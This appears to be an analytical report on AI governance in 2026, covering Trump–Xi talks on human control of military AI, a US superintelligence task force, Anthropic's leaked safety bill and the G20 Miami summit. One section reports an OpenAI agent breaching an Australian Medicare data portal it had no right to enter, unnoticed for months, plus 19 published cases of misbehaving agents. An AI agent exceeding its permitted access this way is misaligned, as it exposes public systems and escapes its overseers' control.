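Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. In *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke writes that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, both countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included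 this.

It is unclear whether any AI executives took part in either round. The reported understandings are between two governments, with no company as a party. In February, Anthropic had lost its Pentagon business partly because it refused to let Claude choose and attack targets with no human involved. Nine months later, two presidents were discussing nearly the same limit. If they turn it into a real agreement, it will bind every American supplier, including those that accepted the Pentagon's terms.

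### The American task force and Anthropic's bill

The United States had not settled which officials would make the rules. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department and the White House science office were competing for influence in September. A White House spokesperson called the story "fake news".

One proposal under discussion was an AI regulator similar to FINRA, the private body, funded by American stockbrokers, that regulates them under the SEC's supervision. This would have given AI companies a formal part in enforcing the rules, which none of the international bodies had offered them. David Sacks, an outside adviser to Trump, opposed any new regulator and argued that plenty of laws already applied to AI.

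On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, the Washington Examiner reported. The choice of an intelligence chief suggests that Trump saw frontier AI largely as a security problem. He created the task force himself and can dissolve it, so companies can lobby it but cannot block it. He still opposed strict regulation, telling foreign leaders on 19 November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

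On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Organisations that evaluate models would not need a licence. The bill would also override some state laws.

Safety advocates objected that Anthropic's leaked draft of an AI safety bill was weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress. Anthropic conceded that the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026).

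The rule about courts is probably partly a response to June, when Lutnick shut down Anthropic's models with a letter and no hearing. If he had needed a judge's approval, he would have had to produce evidence, and there was little evidence of an imminent catastrophe. The government could reply that a dangerous model could do its damage before a judge ruled. Under the bill, a future commerce secretary might still be able to use export law, unless Congress changed that as well.

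American companies often give lawmakers draft bills, but only Congress and the president can turn one into law. So the episode is evidence that Anthropic has influence in Washington, but only limited influence, since the company had to promise changes as soon as its critics could read the text.

### The breach in Australia

In June an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) in the magazine Information Age. The headline indicates that his government was planning stricter rules by November.

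OpenAI had no right to enter the portal, and Australia can pass laws for companies that do business there. But for about three months Australia could not respond, because it did not know that a foreign company's product had entered a public system. OpenAI may not have discovered the breach immediately either. By mid-October it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune.

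The Paris declaration, which Australia had not signed by 10 November, would not have solved this problem. Its signatories, including OpenAI, recognised the value of sharing "timely information on serious cyber and AI control incidents", but they set no deadline and did not require a company to tell the country affected. A national law could impose both requirements, so Australia may do better by legislating than by waiting for an international forum.

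### The G20 and the Miami summit

The next gathering of leaders was the G20 summit in Miami, planned for 14 and 15 December 2026. The United States, which held the presidency, set out its position at a ministers' meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September. Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* that it would ask the other members not to create new institutions for governing AI. Canada was expected to argue for more attention to public trust and safety.

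Lutnick's guests on stage at Chapel Hill were Altman, Huang, Alex Karp of Palantir and Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Hassabis spoke by video with Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office. Lutnick told Axios he wanted people who would "get on the plane", according to Curi.

The executives spoke there as guests of American officials, and some of what they said helped their hosts. Altman and Huang defended the expansion of data centres and warned that countries which rejected AI could fall behind, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Líderes de tecnologia pressionam G20 por 'data centers'* (2026). But the executives disagreed about how dangerous AI was, and the international forum Altman had asked for at Évian in June did not fit well with the American position, since officials were now asking governments not to build one.

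Stan observes that the G20 cannot compel anyone to act, but that governments cite its wording when they act at home. Members normally agree on that wording by consensus, so Washington or its critics could block a sentence they disliked. Carney wanted a body for AI modeled on the Financial Stability Board. Stan notes that the board's chair had just warned G20 finance ministers that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability.

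Companies also had their usual route to the leaders through the G20's official business forum, which met in Washington for three days from 9 November, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *B20 Summit Opens in Washington* (2026). As of 5 December, the organisers do not seem to have announced any role for AI executives at the Miami summit itself, though Trump could still invite some at short notice. He had already excluded South Africa, a full member of the G20, so even a head of state's place at a summit can depend on the host.

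*G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) reports that the American G20 presidency had cut back the agenda and that sources saw the Miami summit partly as a setting for another meeting between Trump and Xi. AI remained on the agenda. *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (Global Governance Media, 2026), a collection of leaders' essays, lists innovation as one of three themes, including support for "super intelligence" that benefits everyone. In the title of his essay, Xi calls for "just, equitable" governance of AI.

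Supporters of common standards would have allies at the G20 summit, since seven of the nine countries that had signed the Paris declaration by 10 November were due to attend, four as members and three as invited guests. They may have a better chance a year later, when Britain chairs the G20. The British government wants to put international AI standards on the 2027 agenda, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026).
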